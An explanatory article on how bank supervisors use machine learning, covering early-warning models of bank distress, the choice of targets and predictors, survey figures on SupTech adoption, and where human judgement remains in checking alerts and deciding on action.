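# Machine learning in bank supervision: which judgements still need people

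## What do bank supervisors do, and where does machine learning come in?

Prudential supervision aims to keep banks and insurers safe and sound, and is distinct from policing how they treat their customers. A bank takes deposits that people can withdraw at short notice and lends the money out for years, so it can look healthy for a long time while its loans go bad. Few depositors could find this out themselves. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel institution that serves central banks, describes supervision as a kind of delegation. Checking a bank is costly and every customer would rather leave it to someone else, so a public authority does it for all of them.

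In the past decade, supervisors have begun to use machine learning, which means programs that derive their rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These programs help them pick out weak banks, suspicious transactions and misreported loans. Supervisors also rely heavily on supervisory judgement, a reasoned assessment of a firm's risks and of what to do about them where no rule dictates the answer. How much of that judgement a program could replace depends a good deal on the part of the job.

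### The three steps of supervision

*Cyborg supervision* (Proudman, 2018) divides supervision into three steps: setting rules and collecting reports; analysis and monitoring; and setting and communicating a strategy to reduce the risks at each firm. James Proudman was then the executive director for deposit-takers at the Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British banks and insurers.

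Computers can help with rule-setting by analysing how rules are linked. The PRA's rulebook ran to 638,000 words in 2018, longer than *War and Peace*, and its parts refer to one another, so a change in one can have unintended effects elsewhere. Bank of England staff measured those links with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's search engine uses. At this step, banks file regular returns on their capital, loans and cash. In 2018 the data normally took four to six weeks to arrive.

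Analysis means working out what the returns show. Proudman's example was credit unions, small and simple lenders that made up about 450 of Britain's 570 or so credit institutions and held 0.07% of the deposit-taking sector's assets. The PRA intervened intensively only when one of them looked likely to fail, to make sure depositors got their money promptly. Bank of England researchers found that a few simple variables had a stable correlation with failure one, two and three years later, so the PRA could use them to direct scarce staff to the lenders most likely to need attention. Credit unions suited this research because supervisors usually step in before a larger bank fails, which leaves hardly any failures of larger banks to study.

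Bank supervisors combine off-site analysis with on-site inspections. In off-site analysis, they read returns, accounts and market data, compare a bank with its peers, and follow trends from quarter to quarter. In on-site inspections, examiners open loan files, test controls and question managers, and so find things that are not in the returns. Inspections are expensive and their findings become outdated. Gambacorta and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Hirtle and Lopez, who argued that the right interval between inspections depends on how fast the information from the last one loses its value. A model that rescores every bank when new returns arrive mainly helps with off-site analysis, though it can also help an authority choose which bank to inspect next.

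American examiners condense what they find into a rating called CAMELS, after its six categories:

- **C**apital adequacy: whether the bank's own funds would absorb the losses its risks could bring.
- **A**sset quality: how many of its loans and investments are likely to go bad, and whether it has set enough aside for them.
- **M**anagement: how well the board and executives identify and control the bank's risks.
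- **E**arnings: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the business and build capital.
- **L**iquidity: whether the bank can meet withdrawals and other payments without selling assets at a heavy loss.
- **S**ensitivity to market risk: how badly a change in interest rates, exchange rates or prices would hurt it.

In the scheme's long-standing form, examiners grade each category from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and then give the bank an overall grade. An examiner may decide that one bad category outweighs the rest, so the overall grade is not an average. A computer can assess much of a bank's capital or earnings from the returns alone, but the returns contain much less information about its management.

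Proudman saw strategy-setting as central to supervision. For each firm it considers critical enough, the PRA identifies the main risks, sets out what the bank should do about them and then follows progress, sometimes over several years. The bank has to carry out the plan, so much depends on whether its board understands the letter that sets it out. Bank of England staff have used machine learning to measure how blunt and personal these letters were, and found that the PRA wrote to firms differently from its predecessor. Proudman thought it highly unlikely that machines would soon make complex judgements of this kind, and expected them to help more with searching a bank's e-mails, minutes and spreadsheets to establish who made a decision and on what information.

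The more recent *High expectation but low integration?* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026) describes supervision as a cycle of planning, risk assessment, engagement with the firm, action and reporting. It gives more prominence to engagement, which Proudman's list passes over. Supervisors discuss their findings with the bank before deciding what to do, and what they hear may change their minds.

### Where the word SupTech comes from

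*Singapore FinTech journey 2.0* (Menon, 2017) introduced the term "SupTech", short for "Supervisory Technology". Ravi Menon, who ran the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), used it at a conference in November 2017 to describe the new technology MAS had begun using to make its supervision more effective and less burdensome for firms. One of the first examples was a system to detect accounts that might be acting together to manipulate share prices. Another, still in development, was to comb through the 3,000 reports of suspicious transactions that financial firms filed each month. Neither tool was meant to find weak banks. MAS also promised to stop asking firms for the same data twice.

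Eight months later, Broeders and Prenio (2018), in *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)*, gave the definition that most later work has adopted: "the use of innovative technology by supervisory agencies to support supervision". The word "innovative" excludes the older databases and spreadsheets that supervisors had long relied on, but the definition is otherwise broad and does not require machine learning. For example, the National Bank of Rwanda, one of the early users they covered, had a system that drew data straight from the computers of more than 600 financial institutions, every 24 hours or in some cases every 15 minutes. This counts as SupTech, although it mostly involves collecting data. Machine learning is used mainly for analysis, though Austria's central bank had also built a prototype that used it to check the quality of incoming data.

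### A small example of machine learning

Suppose a supervisor has old records of 400 small lenders (the numbers in this example are invented). Each record gives two figures from a past return, the lender's capital ratio (its own funds as a percentage of its assets) and the percentage of its loans in arrears. It also shows whether the lender failed within the following two years. The model learns to predict failure within two years, called the target, from the two figures, called the predictors.

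This is supervised learning, because every record comes with the right answer. (The term has nothing to do with bank supervision.) In unsupervised learning the records carry no answers, and the program looks for structure by grouping similar lenders or picking out one unlike the rest. Broeders and Prenio report that researchers at the Dutch central bank did this with payments between banks. The researchers' program learned the main features of the payment data and flagged flows that did not fit. In experiments with real payments, it could detect a bank's liquidity problems ahead of a run. But an unusual flow can have an innocent cause, and the program cannot distinguish those flows from signs of trouble.

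A model can do very well on old cases by memorising them, so the supervisor holds some back. The model learns from, say, 300 of the lenders (the training data) and then makes predictions for the other 100 (the test data), whose outcomes were not used to build it. For banks, training on earlier years and testing on later ones is a harder and more realistic test, because supervisors will use the model to predict outcomes that have not happened yet.

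The simplest model in common use is logistic regression. It adds up the predictors, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training consists of finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For the invented lenders the result might be:

z = −2 − 0.3 × (capital ratio) + 0.25 × (arrears)

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lender with a capital ratio of 10% and arrears of 4% has z = −4, which gives a failure probability of about 2%. For a lender with 4% capital and 12% arrears, z is −0.2 and the probability is 45%. The formula makes it clear why the two differ. In it, each extra percentage point of arrears multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.28 however much capital the lender has, which is a convenient simplification but often wrong.

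A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. To choose each question, the program tries many possible cut-offs and keeps the one that best separates the lenders that failed from those that survived. It then repeats the search within each branch. The first question here might be whether the capital ratio is below 6%. Of the 240 training lenders above that line, 5 failed, so the tree gives any similar lender a 2% probability of failure. For the 60 below the line, the tree also asks whether arrears exceed 8%. Of the 20 lenders with arrears above 8%, 12 failed (60%), compared with 4 of the other 40 (10%). This tree therefore takes arrears into account only when the capital ratio is below 6%. Real credit data also contain sharp jumps in risk. Proudman mentions research on more than 120 million American mortgages in which a small change in circumstances sometimes raised the chance of default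 sharply.

A tree can keep branching until every training lender sits in a box of its own. It then fits the accidents of that sample and predicts badly. The usual remedy is a random forest, which averages the answers of several hundred trees. The program grows each tree from a different random draw of the training lenders and considers only a random selection of predictors at each question, so the quirks of individual trees largely cancel out in the average. However, a forest is harder for supervisors to interpret. An examiner could explain the two-question tree to a bank's board in a minute, but could not take the board through several hundred trees.

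The term "machine learning" is loosely defined. Statisticians were using logistic regression long before the term became fashionable. Proudman declined to call the credit-union tool machine learning because it involved no learning, but added that the Bank was experimenting with a version that did learn.

### How many authorities use these tools

SupTech has spread quickly by the broadest measure, the number of financial authorities using at least one tool. That number rose from 54 in 2022 to 197, across 140 countries, according to Wellington and Resch's *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (2025), which draws on an annual report by the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a university research group. CGAP, a think tank housed at the World Bank, uses the same report in its brief *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* to compare advanced economies, where 85% of authorities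 use SupTech, with emerging and developing ones, where 53% do. The brief's summary applies these percentages to AI-powered tools, but its main text applies them to SupTech of any kind, which is the safer reading.

These figures don't show a steady trend. The Cambridge lab put the gap between richer and poorer countries at 25% in 2023 and 14% in 2024, according to Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025). The increase to 32 points a year later probably has more to do with who answered the survey than with anything the authorities did.

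Figures for AI in particular vary even more. Gambacorta and colleagues used the lab's 2024 survey, in which 76 authorities answered questions about AI. Only 6.6% had fully deployed an AI tool, while 41% had deployed, piloted or begun exploring one. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) describes a benchmarking exercise in which 24.2% of institutions used AI for supervision in 2025 and about three-quarters did in 2026. Only 35 institutions supplied the 2026 data, and they may not be the same ones that answered the year before. The most common use was summarising documents, which is a task for language models. An authority whose staff summarise board minutes with a chatbot counts as a user in this exercise, but might well not have counted as having "fully deployed" an AI tool in the 2024 survey.

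The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers 628 financial firms, AI vendors and authorities, suggests that regulators are behind financial firms in adopting AI. According to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*, 40% of the 130 regulators were still exploring AI and 2% had reached the most advanced stage. Among the financial firms, 40% were in one of the top two stages.

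Supervisors may also have a tool without having built it into their daily work. Chiu and Prenio surveyed 43 authorities between February and April 2026 and found that eight had fully connected their systems for collecting data, assessing risk, monitoring compliance and managing workflow. Another 15 had connected some of them. At the rest, staff may have to move data into a model and results out of it by hand. More than half of the authorities with connected systems used traditional AI such as machine learning for supervision, compared with 40% of those without. All the respondents belonged to an informal SupTech network, so they are presumably keener on the technology than most, and the share of supervisors worldwide with connected systems is likely to be lower.

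These surveys reached different groups and counted different things, and most of them mix bank supervisors with securities, insurance and other regulators. But Gambacorta and colleagues compared supervisory areas and found that financial stability and prudential supervision had the most tools in operation. Even so, many authorities in their sample had none, while one had 45.

### Three places for a person

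People can be involved in three quite different ways, by designing the tool, checking its output, or making the decision, so saying only that they "remain involved" is vague.

In the example of the small lenders, design came first and was easy to overlook. People had to choose what to predict, and they chose failure within two years rather than a loss of a certain size or a poor rating. They also had to choose the predictors, and they settled on two, leaving out others such as the age of the lender's management. Somebody will still have to set the threshold, which is the predicted probability above which the model alerts a person. These choices affect every lender in the country, but the people who make them may never examine an individual lender.

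When an alert arrives, an analyst checks it. If a model puts a lender's chance of failure at 45%, for example, the analyst might find that the return contains a typing error or that the owners put in new money last week. The analyst may then override the model's estimate. This is usually called having a human in the loop, which means that a person must review or approve a model's output before it has an effect. Every agency that Broeders and Prenio interviewed agreed that a human supervisor had to evaluate the output before any follow-up.

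Even when an alert is correct, the supervisor must still decide what to do about the lender. The supervisor might telephone the lender, send in examiners, demand more capital or start to wind it up. Broeders and Prenio point out that SupTech may get much better at finding weaknesses without identifying the appropriate action.

One person may both check and decide, or an authority may keep people at one stage and remove them from another. Chiu and Prenio describe an authority that uses an AI agent, a program that works through several steps towards a goal on its own, to handle regulatory applications. The agent checks that a submission is complete and retrieves data on the applicant. It can then return the application for revision, pass it to a supervisor or approve it. When the agent approves an application without passing it to a supervisor, people have designed the process, but nobody has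 checked that application or decided on it.

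## What should the model be taught to predict?

An early-warning model estimates the chance that a bank will be in distress at a later date. Before anyone can train one, somebody has to decide what counts as distress. In the invented example, each lender either failed within two years or survived. Real banks are harder to sort. A bank may lose most of its capital and then recover. It may merge with a stronger rival over a weekend, or carry on only because the government bought shares in it. Whoever builds the model has to label each of these banks as distressed or not, and there is no set rule for doing so, which makes the choice of what to predict a supervisory judgement.

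### A target built from supervisors' scores

In *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, Suss and Treitel (2019) explained their choice of target in unusual detail. The two Bank of England researchers had 3,181 observations, one per institution per quarter, covering 170 banks and building societies from the third quarter of 2006 to the end of 2012. They compared two versions of logistic regression, a random forest and three other machine-learning methods. Every model used figures that were four quarters old, so it predicted distress one year ahead.

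Actual failure would not work as a target because there were too few cases. Suss and Treitel started with bankruptcies and liquidations, then added distressed mergers, state bailouts and injections of capital by existing investors. Even this broader list contained only 21 British cases since 2001. A list of only bankruptcies and liquidations would also have left out RBS and HBOS, two of the biggest British casualties of the 2008 crisis.

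Instead, Suss and Treitel used confidential scores from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the PRA's predecessor. FSA supervisors graded each bank on a range of risks and gave it an overall score on a ten-level scale. The researchers counted a bank as distressed in any quarter when its overall score was 8 or above, which the FSA classed as high. Panels that included senior managers challenged and approved the official scores, but years could pass between reviews, so the researchers also used the interim scores that front-line supervisors entered whenever they saw fit.

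They gave three reasons for predicting scores rather than failures. Supervisors often deal with a weak bank before the public hears about it, and the scores include such cases. Supervisors also want to step in long before a bank fails, so a warning of failure alone may come too late. And a prediction on a scale that supervisors already use is easier for them to understand.

Using the scores also meant that the models treated banks at levels 7 and 8 as opposites, though they were almost alike, and banks at levels 8 and 10 as the same. The FSA's overall score covered the treatment of customers as well as soundness, so a bank could in principle cross the line between levels 7 and 8 partly because it was selling customers unsuitable products.

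Under this definition, 56.7% of the observations counted as distressed. Scores rose sharply when the financial crisis began and stayed high through the euro crisis. "Distress" here means something like "in the riskier group", which is much weaker than "close to collapse". A supervisor who can visit only a few banks gains little from knowing that a bank is in a group that contains more than half of the observations, and would need the model to rank the banks within that group. In calmer years far fewer banks would have high scores, and Suss and Treitel acknowledged that relationships from such an unusual period might not hold in normal times.

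### Were the scores any good?

If the FSA had misjudged its banks, a model trained on its scores would learn the misjudgements, and there was an obvious reason to doubt the scores. In the years before the crisis, people often described the FSA's approach as "light touch". After the run on Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in September 2007, the FSA hired and retrained staff and began to supervise more intrusively. Suss and Treitel took this change as an admission that the earlier approach had been a mistake.

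The first check covered three banks that had got into serious trouble. Northern Rock's score was in the distressed range in the quarter of the run, and the scores for RBS and HBOS were also appropriate. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test, because three observations drawn at random from the whole sample would all count as distressed about 18% of the time (0.567 × 0.567 × 0.567), although the odds were lower in 2007, before most scores had risen. A high score in the quarter of the run also does not show that supervisors saw the trouble coming. The FSA's own auditors found that its staff had failed to identify and follow up key risks at Northern Rock.

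Next, they compared the scores with the Z-score, a common measure of a bank's distance from insolvency:

Z = (return on assets + capital ratio) / standard deviation of the return on assets

A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 9% and a standard deviation of 2% has a Z-score of 5, so its return would have to fall by five standard deviations to wipe out its capital. Banks that supervisors scored as riskier should have lower Z-scores, and they tended to, but the correlation between the supervisors' scores and the logarithm of the Z-score was weak, at −0.24. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so the two measures share only about 6% of their variation. The weak correlation could mean that supervisors knew things about the banks that were not in the accounts, or that they scored inconsistently.

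Suss and Treitel repeated the exercise with the 1,796 observations from mid-2009 onwards, when the FSA's reforms were largely complete. The random forest still performed best of the six models, though its lead over two of the others was no longer statistically significant. All the models predicted less well, which the researchers attributed to the smaller sample. The main comparison therefore doesn't depend on the pre-crisis scores, but this test could not show whether the later scores were correct.

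### Other places to draw the line

Legal failure is the least disputable target, but it is the least useful one for large banks because it is so rare. *Predicting Distress in European Banks* (Betz, Oprică and colleagues, 2013) studied 546 EU banks with assets of at least €1 billion between 2000 and 2011, a period that included the global financial crisis. It found only 13 cases of bankruptcy, liquidation or default. Counting banks that received state capital, or had the state take on or guarantee some of their assets, added 153 cases, and mergers in distress added another 35. Some cases fell into more than one group, so the total was 194. A model trained on legal failure alone would have learned to treat nearly all the rescued banks as healthy.

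Counting rescues also has a drawback, because a rescue depends partly on politics. Two equally weak banks can get different labels if one government has money to spend and the other does not.

News reports are another possible source. Suss and Treitel describe a 2011 study by Poghosyan and Čihák, who searched the news for words such as "rescue" and "liquidity support" and found 79 episodes of distress at 54 EU banks. This method can pick up trouble that never led to a formal rescue. But journalists write mostly about large, listed banks, so a small savings bank can go through a crisis without appearing in the data. Betz and colleagues call such data "inherently noisy".

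A regulator can also draw a line through the banks' own figures. Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025), in *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*, a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, did this for 176 large banks from 2017 to 2023. They counted a bank as distressed if it came too close to any one of three requirements:

- **Core capital:** the ratio of the bank's highest-quality capital to its risk-weighted assets was no more than 0.5 percentage points above what supervisors required and recommended.
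- **Leverage:** the ratio of capital to all assets, however risky, was within 1 point of the 3% minimum.
- **Liquidity:** the bank's liquid assets were less than 125% of the money it would lose in a severe 30-day outflow. The legal minimum is 100%.

Anyone with the data can check such a target, and it doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion. But each margin is close to the 5th percentile of the observations, so about one in twenty was bound to count as distressed on each measure, whether the banking system was strong or weak. Together the three margins produced 455 cases, or 13.8% of observations, and a bank could be among them without breaking a rule.

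Policy can also change what the figures mean. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the European Central Bank (ECB) temporarily allowed banks to run below the recommended level of capital. A bank that did so would count as distressed under this definition. Malikkidou and Strohbach repeated their analysis without the first three quarters of 2020 and got similar results.

Such a target is also partly circular. If low capital counts as distress and capital is also a predictor, the model is partly forecasting a number from its own past value. Such a forecast may still be useful, but good results would be less impressive than they look.

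### The ECB's mixed definition for small banks

*A new approach to Early Warning Systems for small European banks* combines most of these ideas. In it, Bräuning, Malikkidou and colleagues (2019) describe a model for about 3,000 small euro-area banks, which national authorities supervise directly and the ECB oversees. They counted a bank as distressed if any of the following applied:

- It had breached its minimum capital requirements or buffers, which they used as the sign that it was failing or likely to fail under EU law.
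- It was close to breaching the minimum, and so met the legal conditions for early intervention.
- The authority had removed some or all of its senior managers or board.
- The authority had placed it under special administration or appointed a temporary administrator.
- Its finances were deteriorating rapidly and significantly, in the expert judgement of central bank staff.
- There were signs that it might be unable to pay its creditors or repay deposits.
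- It had gone bankrupt or into liquidation, received state support or had to merge.

This definition produced more than 350 cases of distress in only six quarters. It is broad enough to include a well-capitalised bank with a dishonest chief executive, which a capital threshold would miss. However, two of the seven conditions depend on what the authority did, and a third depends on what its staff thought. If one country's supervisors are quicker to remove managers than another's, the same bank will be classed as distressed in the first country and sound in the second. Cases were spread unevenly across countries. Bräuning and colleagues attribute this to the number of small banks and the state of the economy in each country, but differences in strictness could also have contributed.

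The model was a decision tree that used 12 measures, nearly all of them numerical. When the team checked it against events in 2017, it had identified 79% of the distress cases. Most of the cases it missed began with problems such as poor governance, which the target included but the measures contained hardly any information about. Widening the definition of distress doesn't help a model find cases that don't show up in its data.

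A target also includes a horizon, the time between the prediction and the event. Bräuning and colleagues chose one quarter, because a longer horizon would have left them with fewer cases to learn from. They thought one to three months gave supervisors enough time to act. That seems optimistic, because if returns take four to six weeks to arrive, as they did at the PRA in 2018, up to half of a three-month warning has gone before anyone can run the model. Malikkidou and Strohbach set a minimum of one year. The ECB model had a modest role, however. Supervisors used it to decide which small banks to follow more closely, and its designers insisted it should not trigger any supervisory action.

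The share of observations that count as distressed varies enormously between these studies:

| What counts as distress | Study | Cases | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, liquidation or default | Betz and colleagues | 13 | 0.05% |
| The same, plus state support and distressed mergers | Betz and colleagues | 194 | 0.7% |
| Any of the ECB's seven conditions | Bräuning and colleagues | over 350 | roughly 2% |
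| Little room above capital or liquidity requirements | Malikkidou and Strohbach | 455 | 13.8% |
| Supervisors' score of 8 or above | Suss and Treitel | about 1,800 | 56.7% |

The banks and years differ too, so the definitions don't account for all the variation. But the first two rows cover the same banks in the same years, and the wider definition produced 15 times as many cases.

### How good supervision hides risk

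Bank failures are rare, which makes it hard to train a model to predict them. Successful supervision makes it harder still because it changes which banks fail. Proudman said that in most banking data the link between a bank's condition and its failure is "obscured by the intervening hand of supervision".

Suppose a country has 100 banks with very little capital and 1,000 others (the numbers are invented). If supervisors did nothing, 30 of the first group and 10 of the second would fail. Supervisors know that thin capital is dangerous, so they watch the first group closely and save 27 of the 30. They do nothing about the second group.

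| | Thinly capitalised banks | Other banks | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without intervention | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 30 |
| Failures on record | 3 of 100 (3%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 |

A model trained on the recorded failures would estimate that thin capital triples the risk of failure, when it actually multiplies that risk by 30. If supervisors had saved 29 of the 30 banks, the two groups would have failed at the same rate, making capital appear irrelevant. If they had saved all 30, thin capital would have appeared to protect banks. A warning sign therefore looks less important in the data when supervisors act on it more effectively.

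More data would not correct this. A country with ten times as many banks, supervised in the same way, would give a more precise estimate of the same threefold ratio. The ratio correctly reflects how often thinly capitalised banks fail when supervisors watch them closely, but it would mislead an authority deciding which banks to watch. If the authority relied on it and moved staff away from the thinly capitalised banks, their failure rate would climb back towards 30%.

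A model trained on failures underestimates the dangers that supervisors handle well. Training it on supervisors' scores instead solves this part of the problem. In the example, supervisors must have recognised that at least the 27 banks they saved were risky, and presumably gave them high scores before stepping in, so those banks would count as distressed even though they survived. But supervisors did nothing about the 10 weak banks in the second group, perhaps because they had not noticed the weakness, and those banks may have had low scores until the day they failed. A model trained on scores therefore underestimates the dangers that supervisors overlook.

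The other targets miss some risky banks in similar ways. A target based on state support includes banks that needed public money, but omits a bank whose supervisor quietly persuaded its owners to put in more capital. A target based on falling below a capital threshold also omits that bank if the owners put the money in before it reached the threshold.

### Credit unions, where supervisors mostly stand back

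The distortion should be smaller where supervisors intervene less, as with British credit unions, which the PRA mostly leaves alone. The research behind the credit-union tool that Proudman described is Coen, Francis and Rostom's *The determinants of credit union failure in the United Kingdom* (2017, revised 2018). They counted a credit union as failed when the authorities referred it to the national compensation scheme so that depositors could get their money back. They preferred this to a financial measure such as a fall in capital, partly because using capital to predict capital would be circular.

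Between 2002 and 2015 there were 85 such failures, of which 68 had matching returns. On average about 1% of credit unions failed each year, with a low of 0.2% in 2004 and 2005 and a peak of 2.2% in 2010. Coen and colleagues built separate logistic regressions to predict failure one, two and three years ahead. Small credit unions with little capital and weak earnings were more likely to fail at every horizon. A high share of unsecured loans predicted failure two years ahead, and a shortage of liquid assets predicted it three years ahead.

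The researchers measured how well the models ranked credit unions by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would give 50%. The one-year model reached about 90%, the two-year model 83% and the three-year model 82%. Adding the national unemployment rate raised the one-year figure to 92%. These figures are probably a little high because the models were tested on the same credit unions they were trained on. The researchers also trained the models on 400 randomly chosen credit unions and tested them on the remaining 300 or so, repeating this 1,000 times with different draws. The models still did clearly better than one based on size alone, but were again less accurate at longer horizons.

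Unlike the large-bank studies, this one had a target that nobody could dispute and enough cases to learn from. But the credit unions were still lightly supervised. Those that broke the minimum requirements had to take corrective action, and many troubled ones merged with healthier ones. The number of credit unions in Great Britain fell from almost 600 to under 400 between 2002 and 2012, mainly through such mergers. The study's data contain only 54 failures for 2003 to 2012. Some of the credit unions that merged would no doubt have failed on their own, but the models treated them as survivors.

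The results also don't carry over easily to large banks. A credit union serves people with something in common, such as an employer or a town, and mostly takes savings and makes simple loans. It has no trading business that could lose large sums in a week. But credit unions still fail openly, so researchers can keep testing such models. In *When Credit Unions Struggle*, Hutchison counts six British failures since May 2024, including one credit union where he had been interim chief executive.

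### Can a model trained on supervisors' scores only imitate them?

For large banks, supervisors' scores may be the most practical target. A sceptic would reply that a model trained on them can learn only what supervisors already think, including their mistakes. Reports on the crisis criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to liquidity and capital. If its supervisors gave good scores to banks that relied on funding that could be withdrawn quickly, the model would learn to treat such funding as safe. Testing would not reveal the error, because the model's predictions would be checked against scores from the same supervisors.

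A model that copies supervisors' scores can still be useful if it predicts them early. Suppose supervisors rate a bank at 5 this spring and, after a year of inspections and bad news, at 9 next spring. A model that predicted the 9 from this spring's returns would give them a year to act. It could also rescore every bank each quarter, whereas full reviews may be years apart. Because it learns from thousands of scores, it should smooth out some of the differences between harsh and lenient supervisors, though not the errors they share.

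A model's value for early warning depends on how often it predicts new cases of distress. Imagine 100 banks, of which 55 already have high scores (8 or above). A year later, 50 of those still do, and 5 of the other 45 have joined them. A model that recognised only the 50 continuing cases would find 91% of the distressed banks (50 of 55) without giving supervisors any new information. Suss and Treitel tested their models on banks and quarters not used in training, which is a strict test in other respects. But they counted continuing and new cases together, so their results don't show how often a model would have identified a newly distressed bank before supervisors did. Testing a model only on banks with scores below 8 at the time of the prediction would measure this directly.

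The objection becomes stronger once the model is in use. A supervisor who knows the model has flagged a bank may give that bank a worse score than they otherwise would. That score goes into the next round of training, and the model begins to learn from its own earlier output. An authority can limit this by having supervisors record their scores before they see the prediction.

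## Which data should the model see, and can it explain an alert?

After an authority decides what to predict, it has to choose the predictors. Information missing from the predictors cannot affect the model's output. The choice of predictors also limits how well anyone can explain an alert, because the explanation can refer only to figures the model used.

### From 55 candidates to 31

Suss and Treitel began their models of British banks' risk scores with 55 candidate predictors, which they chose using earlier research on bank distress and the knowledge of Bank of England specialists. Most were growth rates and ratios calculated from confidential returns, with ratios for each of the six CAMELS categories. They also used yearly changes in five measures of the British economy: GDP, unemployment, inflation, share prices and average real earnings, meaning workers' weekly pay after inflation.

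Two of the capital ratios compared a bank's capital with the amount its supervisors required it to hold. British supervisors set this confidential amount for each bank, so these predictors, like the target, reflected their judgement.

Many of the candidates overlapped. A bank with a high ratio of loans to deposits usually has a high ratio of loans to retail deposits too, and a logistic regression then has trouble dividing the weight between them. It might put all the weight on one, or give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one, and still make nearly the same predictions. To find such predictors, Suss and Treitel used the variance inflation factor (VIF):

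VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. The VIF is 1 if they account for none of it and 10 if they account for 90%. The overlap multiplies the margin of error around the predictor's weight by the square root of the VIF, so a VIF of 10 makes the margin about 3.2 times as wide.

The researchers calculated the VIF of all 55 candidate predictors, removed the one with the highest value, and recalculated the rest, repeating this until every value was below 10. They also removed predictors with too many gaps in the data. That left 31, of which 26 described the bank and five the economy.

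The cut-off of 10 is only a common rule of thumb. The formula also does not use the target, so the procedure may discard the better predictor of distress from a pair of near-duplicates. A random forest can predict well without this pruning, because its trees can use either of two similar predictors. But overlap makes a forest harder to explain, because near-duplicates share the credit for a prediction. Using one list for all six models made them easier to compare, but the procedure had tailored that list to logistic regression.

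### Lags, caps and gaps

Because Suss and Treitel used figures four quarters older than the scores, the models learned only from signs that appear a year ahead. They would have given little weight to a sudden loss of deposits a few weeks before a crisis, however serious. Suss and Treitel also tried lags of one, two and three quarters and of two years, and the random forest was best or tied for best at every lag.

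They also capped extreme values. For each predictor they took the range covering the middle half of the observations, and allowed values to lie at most 1.5 times the width of that range beyond either end. The published limits for asset growth were −23.25% and 38.75% a year, which imply that the middle half of the observations lay between 0% and 15.5%. The models therefore treated a bank that had tripled in size as if it had grown by 38.75%. Capping stops a typing error or one very odd bank from distorting a logistic regression. But rapid growth is a classic warning sign, and a supervisor would want to distinguish a bank that grew by 40% from one that grew by 200%.

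The models also needed a value for every predictor, so the researchers dropped any observation with a missing value. Of about 3,700 observations with at least some of the figures, they kept 3,181 and lost roughly one in seven. Dropping observations does little harm if the gaps are random, but if badly run banks file incomplete returns more often, it removes some of the cases that matter most. An alternative is to fill each gap with an estimate and add a predictor that marks which values were missing, so that the model can learn whether missing figures are a warning sign.

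Suss and Treitel left out market prices because many of the banks they studied had no listed shares or traded debt. Share prices react to bad news much faster than quarterly regulatory returns do, although earlier studies that used prices to predict distress had mixed results. An authority that supervises only large listed banks could reasonably include market prices.

### What the returns leave out

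Management was the hardest CAMELS category to measure. The researchers used two stand-ins, the share of a bank's assets that was unsecured and its cost-to-income ratio, which averaged about 68%. A low cost-to-income ratio may mean managers control costs well, but a bank can also lower the ratio by spending too little on risk control. Neither stand-in had a statistically significant link with distress in the logistic regression or the random forest. The models therefore had almost no useful information about how well a bank was run.

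In a blog post about the study, Suss and Treitel acknowledged they had no data that directly measured management, governance or organisational culture. This is a serious gap, because the cases that the ECB's model for small banks missed mostly began with problems such as poor governance. A dominant chief executive or a board that never challenges risk reports may not affect the accounts for years.

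New products cause a similar problem. Regulatory returns are forms with fixed lines, so banks report a new kind of loan under an existing heading until somebody redesigns the form. Until then, the model treats the loan like everything else under that heading. Even after the redesign, the model has no past losses on the product to learn from. A supervisor who has asked the bank how the product works may see the danger sooner.

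### Do the same ratios work for large and small banks?

Saunders and Willison (2021), two Bank of England researchers, tested this in *Measure for measure*, using mid-2007 figures for 118 banks with assets ranging from £3 million to more than £1 trillion. Their three predictors were the leverage ratio, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (in which riskier assets count for more), and the net stable funding ratio, which compares the funding a bank can rely on for a year with the funding its assets require. They had to estimate the net stable funding ratio from older returns.

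A bank counted as distressed if supervisors gave it an overall score of 10, the worst possible, at any time from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Of the 102 banks with scores, 22 met this definition.

Their prediction rule set a minimum for each ratio and flagged any bank that fell below at least one. Higher minimums catch more distressed banks but also flag more sound ones. For each possible share of distressed banks caught, the researchers tried every combination of minimums and kept the one that flagged the fewest sound banks. They did this separately for the 25 scored banks with assets above £5 billion and the 77 smaller ones.

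The ratios worked better for large banks. To catch the same share of distressed banks, the rule had to flag a larger share of sound small banks than of sound large ones. The result held under six definitions of distress and with a lower size cut-off of £1 billion.

This result could be due to small numbers, because only 10 of the large banks were distressed and it is easy to find three minimums that fit 10 cases. Saunders and Willison therefore drew random samples with equal numbers of large and small banks, and the rule still tended to do better for the large ones. But they chose all the minimums with hindsight, so their results show the best such a rule could have done in 2007, not how it would perform on new cases.

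Next they added supervisors' scores, from 1 to 10, for the quality of each bank's governance. When the rule had to catch at least three-quarters of the distressed banks, the scores reduced false alerts for small banks but increased them for large ones. This may be because large banks got into trouble mainly through weak balance sheets, while weak oversight of managers played a bigger part at small ones.

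This suggests that supervisors knew something useful about small banks that was not in the three ratios. But the same supervisors gave both the governance scores and the overall scores, so some of the improvement may only show that they were consistent. A stricter definition avoids this by counting only banks that would have defaulted without government support or a merger. The governance scores generally improved predictions more for small banks across all the definitions, but the stricter one covered at most five small banks.

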